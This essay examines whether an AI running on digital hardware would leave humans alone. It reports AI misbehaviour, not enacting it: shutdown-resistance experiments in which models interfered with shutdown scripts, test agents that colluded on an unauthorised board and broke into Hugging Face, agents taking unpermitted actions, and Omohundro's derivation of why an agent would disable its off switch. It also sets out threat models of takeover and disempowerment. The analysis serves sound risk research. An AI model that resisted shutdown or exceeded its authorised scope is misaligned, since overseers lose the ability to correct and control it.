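# Whether running on digital hardware changes the risk of advanced AI turning against humans

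## The claim that a digital AI would leave humans alone, and how to test it

The substrate argument is the claim that an advanced AI would leave humans alone because its substrate, and so its needs, differ from ours. A substrate is the physical material a mind or program runs on, such as living nerve cells or silicon chips. People usually offer the argument as reassurance in debates about existential risk, the risk that AI ends the human species or permanently ruins its prospects. A program doesn't need the food, water, breathable air and mild climate that humans need, so the two may have little to fight over.

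Other people start from the same difference and reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that a machine with no use for air or farmland has no reason to keep either in good condition. Both arguments skip several steps. Most of those steps concern the AI's goals, who could stop it, and what would happen to people if nobody did, and have little to do with whether the AI runs on chips or nerve cells.

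### The terms

A digital substrate is hardware that stores a program as exact symbols, so people can copy the program without loss and run it on another machine. For example, an app behaves the same on a new phone as it did on the old one, whereas nobody can copy a pianist's skill from one brain into another.

Superintelligence means an AI far more capable than humans at almost every task that takes thought. Such a system would outdo the best human teams at chemistry, law, military planning and salesmanship, whereas a chess engine can only play chess. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report he wrote at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, sets a lower bar. The systems he worries about beat the best humans at some set of tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy, engineering and persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they model the world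 well enough to represent what power over people would gain them. Even if a superintelligence might have no interest in our power stations, that is no reason to expect the same of a system that is merely better than us at engineering and persuasion.

An AI is misaligned if its goals conflict with what its developers or people in general want. Suppose a hospital rewards a scheduling system for short waiting lists, and the system learns to drop patients from the list. The system earns its reward without any malice, but neither the hospital nor its patients wanted people dropped. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, base their whole analysis on the point that an AI needs neither consciousness nor hostility to do catastrophic harm. Words such as "want" and "goal", applied to an AI, are likewise best read as shorthand for what its behaviour steers towards.

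Loss of control occurs when an AI acts against its overseers' wishes and they can no longer correct or stop it. For example, a bank might find its trading system moving money without permission, revoke the system's access, and then discover copies still trading from rented servers that nobody can locate. The program was only misbehaving until the shutdown failed, at which point the bank lost control of it.

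The last term is instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different goals give an agent the same intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. An AI looking for a malaria vaccine and an AI selling shoes could both use more money and computing power, and neither could continue its task after being switched off. Sienicki and Sienicki note that an AI may have no reason to avoid shutdown if its task is complete, if another system can take over, or if its objective ranks an authorised shutdown above continuing. They add that an incentive in an idealised model doesn't show that a trained system will act on it. The strength of the incentive therefore depends on the system, and the thesis alone isn't enough to support an argument for doom.

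### What "leaving humans alone" would have to rule out

People who say that an AI would leave us alone usually have extinction in mind. Sienicki and Sienicki separate three endpoints:

- Extinction means that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. A disaster that killed billions would fall short of it.
- Irreversible collapse means that humanity has permanently lost the capacity to keep or rebuild a viable civilisation, though people may still be alive. Recovery needn't restore today's institutions to count as recovery.
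- Permanent disempowerment means that humans have lost meaningful influence over the future and any realistic way of regaining it. They might be numerous and prosperous all the same.

The endpoints can overlap, but evidence for one isn't evidence for another. Sceptics are right to insist that extinction needs the strongest evidence. People live all over the planet, some of them depend very little on modern infrastructure, and an AI that wrecked every government and power grid would still need another way to reach the survivors.

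The first problem for the substrate argument is disempowerment. An AI could make every important decision while letting eight billion people go on living in comfort. It would have left them alone in the ordinary sense, but it would also have disempowered them. Arguing that the AI has no use for human bodies or human food doesn't rule this out. Whether this outcome would be a catastrophe is partly a question of values. Carlsmith makes it a separate premise, and says he isn't assuming that humans should always keep power, only that they should avoid having it taken by systems they have lost control over.

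### Five forms of the argument, and its opposite

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) give some idea of who holds these views. They used language models to extract chains of reasoning (a conclusion plus the premises offered for it) from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, which has many guests from AI research, between April 2018 and March 2026. They found 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic and 106 pessimistic. Their catalogue lists how many speakers made each argument but doesn't name them. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted chains and had no reservations about 196, so the extraction looks sound. However, the guests of one podcast aren't a sample of experts, and the counts show only which arguments circulate, not whether they are good.

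The substrate argument comes in at least five forms.

- A digital system has no drives of its own. Natural selection gave humans their taste for dominance, while engineers design AI, so the taste never gets in. Five podcast guests argued this, which makes it the most popular of the five in the catalogue.
- It needs different resources. What the machine consumes lies outside what people live on. One guest held that beings of astronomically different capability have domains of interest that don't conflict, and people in online debates make a similar case from ants, which carry on living beside humans who could wipe them out.
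- It would go to space. Room, sunlight and metal are plentiful there, and a machine can do without air. Four guests held a neighbouring view, that machines make space expansion vastly easier, but they were arguing that something of Earth's life could outlast us if biological humans died.
- It needs us for upkeep. Chips and power stations fail without human workers, so an AI that brought down civilisation would go down with it, and some humans would survive. One guest made this argument, and the Victorian writer Samuel Butler had already conjectured that machines would treat us kindly because they depended on us.
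- It would stay in a "digital realm". Three guests thought that advanced AIs might be fascinated by human life at first, then lose interest and turn to one another.

Several of these five versions of the claim contradict each other, so they don't add up to five independent reasons for calm. An AI that could leave for space and prosper there would no longer need humans to maintain it. An AI with no drives would have no reason to leave. Dependence on human upkeep is most plausible for early systems, while the indifference of a vastly superior mind is plausible, if at all, only for much later ones. Someone who switches from one version to another in response to objections is therefore describing several different AIs.

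The opposite claim is that an artificial substrate makes human extinction more likely, for two separate reasons. First, Carlsmith lists speed, memory, and ease of editing and copying among the ways computers can outdo brains, and these advantages would make an AI harder to beat. Second, a machine does not need breathable air, whereas a human tyrant is threatened by anything that poisons the air everyone shares. The most developed version of this second argument is Forrest Landry's substrate-needs convergence, the thesis that self-sustaining machines would be selected to reshape the environment for their own hardware until living things could no longer survive in it.

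Little of the mainstream worry depends on either reason. The most common pessimistic argument in the catalogue of Koçak and colleagues, supported by 12 speakers, is that AI becomes vastly more capable while its goals diverge from human welfare. In this argument, the AI adopts subgoals such as self-preservation and acquiring resources, and it overrides or displaces us because most possible goals have no place for humans. None of these steps refers to silicon, so anyone who cites the hardware in reply has to explain which step it would prevent.

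### How humans would come to harm

An AI whose goals conflict with ours could harm us because we threaten it, because we have something it wants, or as a side effect of what it does.

Humans are a threat to an AI as long as they can switch it off, retrain it or build a rival. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how an AI could come to resist people without fearing or hating them. If its objective is fixed and makes no allowance for authorised shutdown, futures in which people interrupt it may score lower than futures in which they don't, so resisting can come out as the better option. Carlsmith contrasts an AI that gains from avoiding correction, and so would actively oppose it, with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not work against the cleanup.

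Humans also control land, electricity, chip factories, money, and legal authority. An AI that could use these might take them, and the people who depended on them would suffer even if the AI had no interest in those people.

An AI could harm humans as a side effect, without even wanting anything they own, just as a company can flood a village by damming a river to generate power. Developers leave things out when they write down an objective, and Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a more capable system may find ways to exploit the gaps that a weaker one would have missed. If the objective leaves out the state of the atmosphere, the system could achieve it while ruining the atmosphere.

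Suppose the argument from different needs is entirely correct, and the AI has no use for anything humans consume. It then has no reason to compete with humans for resources, but they can still switch it off. It would lose as much from a shutdown as an AI that shared our needs, so the threat is unchanged. Its activities could also still harm humans as a side effect. The difference in needs may even make this risk worse, since an AI that needed clean air would have its own reason to notice when the air went bad. The argument therefore addresses, at most, conflict over resources, which is one of three ways humans could come to harm.

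The other forms of the claim have different gaps. A digital system with no drives would have much less motive to treat humans as threats or as holders of resources, but it would still cause side effects if it carried out a badly written instruction. Dependence on human upkeep gives an AI a reason to keep its maintenance workers alive, but no reason to let them near the off switch or to hand back authority. An AI in the "digital realm" would still depend on servers that stand in buildings, draw current from the grid, and have human owners who can unplug them.

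### Three questions

Sorting these arguments takes three questions.

1. How likely is it that the AI's goals conflict with ours?
2. If they do conflict, how likely is the AI to win?
3. If it wins, what happens to humans?

For each question, one should also ask whether the answer would change if the same AI ran on another substrate, such as nerve cells grown in a laboratory. This isolates the effect of digital hardware. Careful training by developers may be a good reason to think a conflict of goals is unlikely, but it would presumably also help with a laboratory-grown brain, so it doesn't support the substrate argument. If the answer is the same on every substrate, the hardware doesn't affect that part of the risk, however high or low it is.

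The questions condense an argument by Carlsmith that has six premises, each conditional on the ones before: (1) it becomes possible and affordable to build powerful planning systems by 2070; (2) there are strong incentives to build and deploy them; (3) systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than superficially attractive ones that would; (4) some deployed systems do seek power in this way, with very damaging results; (5) this scales up until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power; and (6) that loss is an existential catastrophe. The first two premises are background. The third and fourth correspond to the conflict of goals, the fifth to who wins, and the sixth to what becomes of us. Carlsmith put the probability that all six are true at about 5% in April 2021 and at more than 10% a year later. The structure of the argument doesn't depend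 on these estimates, which are now dated.

Carlsmith writes that the general worry about creating agents much more intelligent than ourselves "would apply, in similar ways, to new biological agents". He cites the differences between brains and computers as a reason to expect very large gaps in ability. This suggests that the hardware mainly affects who would win a conflict, and has much less effect on whether humans and AI have conflicting goals.

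Most disagreements in this debate are of the kind the questions address. When Koçak and colleagues compared optimists with pessimists on existential risk, they found that 40% of the underlying disagreements were about cause and effect, 26% were about forecasts, and only 11% were about values.

It's tempting to treat the answers as three probabilities and multiply them:

P(goals conflict) × P(AI wins, given a conflict) × P(humans reach one of the endpoints, given that it wins)

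Multiplying the factors is legitimate for estimating the risk that a misaligned AI prevails over human resistance, but Sienicki and Sienicki warn against treating any such product as the whole risk from AI. If one factor is zero, the product is zero, yet for many of the factors people put into these formulas, a zero would not eliminate the risk. An AI with no autonomy can still help a human attacker. One that doesn't persist for long can still take a single action whose consequences spread after it has stopped running. People may also hand over authority gradually, because each step looks sensible, until they can't take it back, without the AI having to overcome any resistance.

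Their own bookkeeping keeps such cases apart. Let C be a civilisation-scale catastrophe that AI helps to bring about, E the event that humanity reaches at least one of the three endpoints, and Q the probability of avoiding all three given the catastrophe. Then

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

The last term covers cases with no disaster along the way, such as gradual disempowerment. The equation follows from the rules of probability and doesn't provide an estimate of the risk, nor do the Sienickis offer one. Their paper is a conceptual analysis that helps keep claims separate, but it isn't evidence about how large the risk is. For judging the substrate argument, the three questions cover AI turning against humans but not a dictator with an obedient AI, who would be dangerous whatever hardware the AI ran on.

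The most common error in arguments about substrate is to infer low risk from one favourable answer. Suppose, for illustration, that a conflict of goals has a probability of 50%, that the AI wins such a conflict 40% of the time, and that its victory leads to one of the endpoints half the time. The product is 10%. If someone then shows convincingly that the AI would have no use for farmland, and the last figure falls from 50% to 30%, the risk drops to 6%, which is lower but still substantial. Pessimists can make the same mistake in reverse, by showing that a superintelligence could beat us and treating extinction as settled. One probability can bring the product close to zero only if it is itself close to zero. For the fate of humans after an AI victory, that means close to zero for people as threats, as owners and as bystanders.

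## Can a digital system have goals that conflict with ours?

Some people accept the substrate argument without asking what an AI would consume, because they think a computer can't have goals of its own that could conflict with ours. If they are right, the first factor in the product is close to zero and the rest of the debate hardly matters. This view is still current. *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, fully accepts that a crafty AI bent on destroying humanity could do it, but questions whether we should reason about AI as though it had preferences at all.

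There are three main arguments for this view. Each starts with a claim about what a computer is and has to show that something follows about what it will do, because only claims about behavior bear directly on the risk. A heat-seeking missile feels nothing about the aircraft it follows, but it can still kill the pilot.

### The argument from evolution

The best-known version of the argument is *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 Scientific American article by the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. They write that intelligence is the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, but that it doesn't determine the goal. Animals got their drive to survive from natural selection. Among our primate ancestors, intelligence also helped individuals become dominant, which is why we tend to confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. They argue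 that AI systems didn't go through natural selection, so they had no need to develop a survival instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals we give them.

LeCun and Zador conclude from the behavior of other intelligent animals that dominance-seeking has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. Male Asian elephants fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate, while the females live in close cooperative groups without clear hierarchies. Female orangutans don't seek dominance either.

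These premises all concern behaviour and its causes. None depends on whether machines are conscious, and the article even asks why a *sentient* AI would want to take over. This makes the argument more relevant than many of its rivals.

The animal evidence supports the claim that intelligence alone produces no desire for power, and most people who worry about AI would agree. But LeCun and Zador's conclusion also assumes that evolution is the only way a system can come to protect itself. They don't defend this assumption, and it seems false. A delivery drone trained with rewards only for delivering parcels will learn to avoid power lines, because a crashed drone delivers nothing. It will protect itself without any evolved instinct to do so.

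Setting goals for a system is also harder than the phrase "whatever goals we set for it" suggests. The hospital in the previous section set a goal and got a scheduling system that dropped patients from the list. LeCun and Zador mention Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics, which forbids robots to harm humans, but writing down a law is much easier than getting a trained system to follow it. Evolved drives may also reach language models indirectly, since the models learn from text written by people who feared death and sought status. This possibility shouldn't be overstated. *Will AIs have human-like emotions?*, a supplement on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, warns against assuming that a language model has human wants just because it imitates humans well.

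The argument is about a system's history, not its hardware. If someone bred programs for thousands of generations by making them compete for memory, the argument would give no reassurance about the survivors, even though they ran on ordinary chips.

LeCun also argued that the whole debate was idle until someone had the beginnings of a design for autonomous AI with non-trivial intelligence, as The Next Web's *Why Facebook's AI guru isn't scared of killer robots* (2019) reported. That was a fair point in 2019, but people can now examine the behaviour of autonomous systems. In the chain of reasoning that Koçak and colleagues extracted from what he said on the Lex Fridman podcast, he also expects gradual development and effective countermeasures, such as personal AI assistants that filter out manipulative messages. Those are reasons to think that we would cope with dangerous AI, and they could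 be good ones even if the evolution argument is bad.

### The argument from symbol manipulation

The philosopher John Searle also thought that computers wouldn't rise up, but for a different reason. His argument in *What Your Computer Can't Know* (2014), a review of two books including Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, relies on his older thought experiment of the Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook for matching Chinese characters to one another. His answers look fluent to people outside the room, but he understands none of them. According to Searle, a computer running a program is in the same position.

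Set out as steps, the argument runs:

1. A program consists of formal rules for handling symbols. (This is about what a program is.)
2. Minds have content, meaning that thoughts are about something, and formal rules don't guarantee content. A computer therefore has no beliefs or desires just because it runs a program. (Inner life.)
3. Without consciousness, a malicious motive can't be real. (Inner life.)
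4. So superintelligent computers won't set out to destroy us on their own. (Behaviour.)

Philosophers have disputed step 2 for decades, but we don't need to settle it here. The problem is the move from step 3 to step 4, which infers a prediction about behaviour from a claim about experience. Searle anticipated the question of why appropriate behaviour isn't enough. He agreed that it is enough for flying a plane or winning at chess, but held that a malicious superintelligence is only a worry if the malice is real.

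In *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?*, a post for Oxford University Press's blog, Häggström argues that the Chinese room argument wouldn't rule out an uprising even if it were correct. Searle conceded that a program on a silicon chip might in principle duplicate all the outward behaviour of a human brain. Häggström imagines such a duplicate of a woman. She can form the desire to wipe out humanity, so her duplicate can form a "z-desire" (z for zombie), an internal state that produces the same actions as the desire would.

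His other example is a chess program that scores positions with a formula and tunes the numbers in that formula by playing many fast games against versions of itself. It may come to give a high score to positions that combine certain pawn structures with two rooks on the same file. It then tends to put its rooks there, although no programmer asked for it. The program behaves this way even if, as Searle could insist, it doesn't really choose or want anything.

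The two sides don't disagree about I/O devices and weapons either, since Searle himself found it easy to imagine robots that a conscious person had programmed to kill everyone in sight. He ruled out a machine arriving at such a course by itself, but the chess program shows on a small scale how a system can arrive at aims that nobody specified. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), a reply from MIRI, a research institute that works on the dangers of advanced AI, credits Searle with drawing out real ambiguities in our concepts of mind but objects that his review barely engages with Bostrom's ideas. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, the other critic discussed in that reply, has spoken of "sentient volitional intelligence" as a single distant achievement (quoted in Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy's 2023 survey, *AI Risk Skepticism*). But sentience and volition may well be separable,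 and only volition, in the thin sense of steering towards outcomes, matters for whether a machine is dangerous.

Searle concedes that a machine could duplicate human behaviour without being conscious, so his defenders can't argue that some dangerous ability, such as long-range planning, requires consciousness. Whether machines are conscious matters a great deal for how we should treat them, but knowing the answer wouldn't let us predict what they will do to us.

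### The argument from living agency

The chess program's goals are confined to the game, and a sceptic could reasonably say that this limit is what matters. The biologist and philosopher Johannes Jaeger makes a detailed argument along these lines, and it is the only one of the three that depends on how digital computers work.

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, begins with how a living cell makes itself. Its metabolism produces proteins and fats, which assemble into working parts such as the membrane. The membrane controls what goes in and out, which keeps the interior in the state that metabolism requires. Each part helps to produce the others, and if this process stops, the cell dies. Jaeger thinks this self-production, called autopoiesis, gives every organism, even a bacterium, the goal of continuing to exist, without anyone having assigned it.

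An algorithm, by contrast, does no work to maintain itself. People can store it, erase it and load it again a year later without affecting its performance. Its objectives, data and computing environment all come from outside. Jaeger adds that it operates in a "small world", where every problem is precisely defined. Organisms live in a "large world", where information is scarce and often misleading, and they must work out what matters before they can solve anything. He concludes that an unaligned general AI running free of its computing environment is extremely unlikely.

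In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) define natural agency as a living system's ability to initiate actions according to its own internal norms. They argue that only a precarious being can have true internal motivation, because only such a being has something to lose.

The claims that an algorithm has no stakes and that its purposes are borrowed are about what it takes to count as a true agent. They aren't quite claims about consciousness, since Jaeger grants agency to bacteria, but no definite predictions about behaviour follow from them either. The claims that an algorithm can't cope with ill-defined problems and can affect the world only through people are about behaviour, and experience could prove them wrong.

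Even if the claims about agency are right, they don't protect against the standard danger, in which people give a system a goal and it pursues that goal in a way they didn't want. Jaeger accepts that algorithms can have purposes, some autonomy and models of the physical world. In a later paper, he, Riedl and colleagues also accept that people can impose external motivation on a system, which then imitates aspects of the internal kind. These capacities and an imposed goal are enough for a conflict, even if the system has no motivation of its own.

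Jaeger makes bolder claims about behaviour than LeCun or Searle. Of the seven features he requires for general intelligence, he thinks algorithms can properly handle only reasoning, problem solving and some forms of learning. He puts common sense, setting and adjusting goals, handling ambiguity and creating new representations of what one knows out of reach in the current framework. If he were right, an AI might be too limited to be much of a threat. But his position has been hard to defend, because current systems write software from vague instructions and work round obstacles that nobody described to them. Jaeger could reply that this is only mimicry, which may preserve his definition of agency. But mimicry this good can still do damage, so the reply would give no reason to think AI is too limited to be a threat.

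His position is also hard to use as an argument about substrate. He writes that life differs from other matter in its organisation, not its ingredients, and predicts that general AI, if anyone ever creates it, will come from a biological laboratory. His reassurance therefore covers only today's digital architecture, not artificial minds in general.

### How having a goal can lead to self-preservation

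The usual reply to all three arguments comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he argues that a robot whose only goal is to play good chess would be dangerous without special precautions. His reasoning is an early version of instrumental convergence, and it does not rely on evolution, feelings or metabolism.

1. The robot has a goal, and it ranks possible futures by how well they meet it.
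2. It can predict what will follow from its actions, and from the actions of the people around it.
3. It can therefore see that if someone unplugs it, it will win no more games. Futures like that rank low.
4. If it can cheaply make such a future less likely, that option comes out ahead, so it protects itself.
5. More computing power would improve its play, and money would buy chess books and tutors. Futures in which it has these rank higher, so it tries to acquire them.
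6. If someone rewrote its goal, it would stop working towards the present one. It therefore guards the goal as well.

In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), published on his site Self-Aware Systems, Omohundro adds that the robot may copy itself and spread the copies out, so that losing any one of them matters less. In an example from a Scientific American article, a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee has a reason to disable its off switch, even if nobody built in a wish to live, because it can't fetch coffee when it's switched off.

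A little algebra shows what the argument depends on. Let W be the number of games the robot expects to win if it carries on. Let q be the probability that people switch it off if it does nothing to stop them, and c the cost of making sure they can't, measured in games lost. Leaving the switch alone is worth (1 − q) × W, and disabling it is worth W − c. The robot does better by disabling it whenever

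c < q × W

With 1,000 games ahead and a 10% chance of shutdown, any method that costs fewer than 100 games is worth it. But suppose the designers count an authorised shutdown as being worth S games. The condition becomes

c < q × (W − S)

If S equals W, the robot has no incentive to resist shutdown. If S is larger than W, the robot would gain from being off and might try to provoke a shutdown, which is a separate problem. The incentive to resist also depends on how much work remains and how easy it is to resist.

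People often illustrate the reply with Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. If you threaten one of its pawns, it defends the pawn, counterattacks, or gives it up for something better, and it exploits any careless move. It does this without fearing loss or enjoying victory. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, another supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, makes the same point about Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. A human player who lost all passion for chess would play badly, but Deep Blue played superbly without any, because it found its moves in a different way. The best way to predict such a program's move is to ask which move is most likely to win.

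Stockfish shows that a machine can behave as if it wanted something without feeling anything, which is enough to answer Searle, but it doesn't show that such a machine will protect itself. If you close the program in the middle of a won game, it will do nothing to stop you, because its only options are chess moves and its model of the world contains no users or off switch. It meets the first step of Omohundro's derivation but not the second. The dangerous chess player in his paper is much more capable than any chess engine and also understands electricity and people.

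### Where the derivation is weak

Omohundro assumes a robot that judges everything by one goal and keeps that goal over time. This is a substantial assumption, and current systems only partly meet it.

The same language model may pursue a task persistently under one set of instructions and drop it under another. If the way a request is phrased changes how the model ranks outcomes, it may have no single goal to protect. Many tasks are also short. A system that has to answer one question in the next minute has a very small W, and it would lose more than it gained from almost any attempt at resistance.

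The derivation also assumes that nothing but the goal matters to the system. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a critical post on the site of the Responsible Intelligent Systems project, sums up Omohundro's paper as claiming that for goal-seeking systems, the goals will always justify the means. That describes an agent with one quantity to maximise, but a good accountant works hard for her clients for years and still won't forge a receipt. A system could likewise pursue its goals persistently and keep to limits, if its developers managed to train it that way.

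The theory has exceptions. Omohundro discusses unusual systems that would have reason to change their own goals. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible, and a weaker AI that destroys itself to make way for a stronger one with the same goal. These cases are odd, but they show that "almost any goal" refers to the range of conceivable goals. How often training produces each kind of goal is an empirical question.

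However, developers are working to make the assumption true. A customer who pays for an agent to run a project for a week wants it to keep pursuing the objective and get past obstacles. *Will AIs have human-like emotions?* argues that AIs will act as if they want things because such behaviour helps them win. I therefore expect the objections about consistency and short tasks to weaken as agents improve. This reasoning doesn't extend to the point about limits, because an agent can be useful without ignoring them. Researchers can test whether agents respect limits under pressure.

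### What AI agents did in 2025 and 2026

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025), of the non-profit Palisade Research, tested this directly in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*. They gave models a series of simple maths problems on a computer that the models could operate. Partway through, the models saw a notice that the computer was about to shut down, which would leave the remaining problems unsolved. The researchers recorded whether the models allowed the shutdown or interfered with the shutdown mechanism. Some models interfered even when explicitly told not to, and in one case this happened in 97% of runs. Results differed greatly between models and also changed with the strength and clarity of the instruction.

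Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, offered a more innocent explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* The models had one instruction to finish the problems and another to allow the shutdown, and may simply have prioritised the wrong one. When the researchers specified that allowing the shutdown came first, the models they tested stopped resisting. They tested fewer models than Palisade did, so this doesn't explain every case. But if one added sentence can remove a behaviour, the behaviour is unlikely to come from a fixed drive to survive. The experiments fit Omohundro's inequality at a very small scale, since interfering had almost no downside for the model and a little work remained to be done.

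The most serious case so far happened outside any simulation. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI agents can do on their own, published an investigation the following month. About 1,200 agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them took part in the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying to understand how the test was scored more than to steal the answers.

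This counts against Jaeger's prediction that algorithms would remain confined to a symbolic realm and affect the world only through people. People had supplied the computers and the task, but nobody decided that the agents should attack an outside company. The attack also counts against LeCun and Zador's assurance that even in the worst case the robots will remain under our command. The agents had no evolutionary past and no metabolism, and the effect on Hugging Face was the same whether or not they were conscious.

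The incident is weaker evidence for a lasting hostility to humans. If METR is right, the agents attacked for the sake of the test they were taking, though METR inferred this motive and hedges the claim. Systems trained to get high scores would be expected to take an interest in the scorer, and that interest is no sign that they cared about Hugging Face or about people in general. The 700 participants were also in contact with one another, so they don't count as 700 independent decisions to attack.

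The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found this behaviour concentrated in a small share of runs. Across 122 runs, agents took 19 actions they had no permission to take, all of them in 10 runs (about 8%). With so few affected runs, the true rate for that set-up could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 14%, and it may be quite different for other models and tasks. Still, a company that starts thousands of such runs a day can't treat 8% as negligible.

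Together, these results make it hard to argue that a digital system will stay within its authorised scope because it has no desires. Agents sometimes exceed that scope when doing so helps with a task. This can cause real damage, and a more capable agent with a longer task could cause more. But a plan to remove humans from power would require a goal that lasts beyond the task, and none of this evidence shows an agent with such a goal.

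Researchers would need different evidence to show that a system has a goal that conflicts with ours. The same unwanted aim would have to appear in unrelated tasks and under differently worded instructions. It would also have to persist after the assigned work was finished, and the agent would have to pursue it even when that meant doing worse at its task. An agent that disabled its off switch after finishing its work would be much more worrying than one that did so with three maths problems left to solve.

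## Would a digital AI compete with humans for energy, land and materials?

An AI with its own goals might still want nothing that humans own. Some people argue that an AI's needs would differ from ours, so it would not take what we live on even if it were powerful and indifferent to us. Whether they are right depends more on which resources the AI uses, and especially how much of them, than on what it is made of.

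### The case for no competition

The best argument that a digital AI might not compete with humans for energy is that a superintelligence might find sources we have no use for, including some we haven't thought of. Greater ability gave humans energy sources that ants had no use for. Ants live on organic matter, while humans also burn oil, split uranium and collect sunlight. Putting solar panels on a roof, for example, takes nothing from the ants in the garden.

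Defenders also argue that an AI of roughly human ability might well compete with us for electricity from our power stations, but that we could still bargain with it at that stage. By the time it was vastly more capable, they say, it would have moved on to other sources of energy and would be unlikely to bother dismantling our houses for materials. They usually admit that machines would sometimes harm people incidentally, as people do when they step on ants, but doubt that this would end humanity.

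Some of this is right. A being with better options than our power stations would presumably use them.

But ants are an unusually safe example, because they are tiny and can live almost anywhere. Palm-oil growers don't want orangutans' food or bear them ill will, but they clear the forests orangutans live in because they want the land. Humans are closer to the orangutans' position, since growing our food takes up roughly a third of the world's land. Even ants can be harmed if there are enough solar panels, since a field of them, unlike a few on a roof, shades the plants ants depend on.

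History is also evidence against the idea that more capable beings use fewer resources. Farmers used more energy than hunter-gatherers, and industrial societies use far more than farmers did. The side effects grew too, since drilling for oil does more damage than chopping wood. This pattern could break if there is a source of enormous power that disturbs nothing humans need. But nobody can name one, and a source based on undiscovered physics could just as easily have worse side effects than oil.

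### Gause's law

Ecologists have a more exact version of the idea that different needs allow coexistence. In 1934 the Soviet biologist Georgii Gause put two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled pond organism, into one flask with one food supply, and one died out. Gause's law, also called the competitive exclusion principle, holds that two species competing for the same limiting resource can't coexist indefinitely at stable numbers. Even a slight advantage lets one species drive out the other, unless the weaker competitor shifts to a different way of living.

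A resource is limiting if a population would grow given more of it. Cows and horses in the same field don't compete for oxygen, because they will never run short of it, but they may well run short of grass and have to compete for that.

A population uses up its limiting resource until just enough is left to keep its numbers steady. Suppose one species of plankton needs 5 units of nitrogen in the water to maintain its numbers and another needs only 3. The second species keeps growing until nitrogen falls to 3, which is too little to sustain the first, so the first dies out. Two species can coexist if there are two limiting nutrients and each species can maintain its numbers on less of one of them than the other species needs.

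Even animals with very different bodies can compete for resources. *An experimental study of competition between seed-eating desert rodents and ants* describes how researchers fenced off desert plots of a tenth of a hectare. Plots kept free of rodents had 71% more ant colonies than untouched plots, and plots kept free of ants had 20% more rodents. The rodents and ants competed because both eat seeds and there weren't enough for both.

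Ants and rodents that compete for seeds in the same deserts still live permanently side by side (Davidson, Inouye and Brown, 1984, *Granivory in a desert ecosystem*). They specialise to some extent in seeds of different sizes. By eating large seeds, rodents may also hold back plants that would otherwise crowd out the small-seeded ones that ants rely on. This evidence is mixed for the substrate argument, because a silicon AI could compete with humans despite having nothing physically in common with us, but competition can shrink a population without wiping it out.

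Ugo Bardi applies Gause's law to AI in *The Limits to AIs*, an essay he wrote with the AI model Claude. He says the law applies to anything that spreads in varying forms, some more successfully than others, whether or not it wants anything. This includes AI models, because developers copy the ones that perform well. Bardi expects the first competition to be over land, which AIs would need for solar panels and people need for fields, and he says humans risk being crowded out by the panels.

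Bardi still thinks AIs and humans would end up coexisting. Trees outcompete grass by shading it, but grass survives above the treeline, where trees can't live. He expects a similar boundary between AIs and humans, because solar panels work best in deserts, where few people live, and work badly in wet tropical forests, under persistent cloud and at high latitudes. He estimates that 30 to 40% of ice-free land is bad for panels but decent for people. He thinks that in the long run AIs would do most of their growing in space.

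The treeline comparison is imperfect, because trees can't survive above the treeline, while solar panels in a cloudy country still produce some power. Bardi concedes that AIs could cover such places too, so his argument depends on space drawing them away. He also assumes that AIs wouldn't bother with uranium, though nuclear reactors work just as well under cloud. Data-centre companies already have conditional agreements to buy power from 45 gigawatts (GW) of planned small reactors, up from 25 GW at the end of 2024, according to *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, a release from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body.

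Even in Bardi's happy ending, humans would be disempowered, though they might be content. AIs would have mined whatever minerals were left, and a smaller human population would recycle the ruins of the previous civilisation, perhaps living mainly by farming.

### Why a digital realm needs mines

An AI that cared only about digital things, such as proofs, simulations or conversations with other AIs, might still compete with humans for resources. In *Wouldn't AI only care about the digital realm?*, another supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the digital realm depends on physical infrastructure. Humans have no inborn interest in what lies a hundred metres underground, but they dig enormous pit mines because they want things made of metal. They don't eat silage (fermented grass), but farmers make a great deal of it to feed the cattle that people eat. Likewise, an AI that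 cared only about theorems could prove more of them with more processors, which take metal to build and power to run.

These examples show that a purely digital interest can create physical demands, but not how large those demands would be. An AI that wanted to finish one proof might need a data centre for a month, while an AI that wanted as many proofs as possible would never have enough data centres. The size of the demand depends on whether the goal has a stopping point, which is determined by the AI's training and instructions rather than its hardware.

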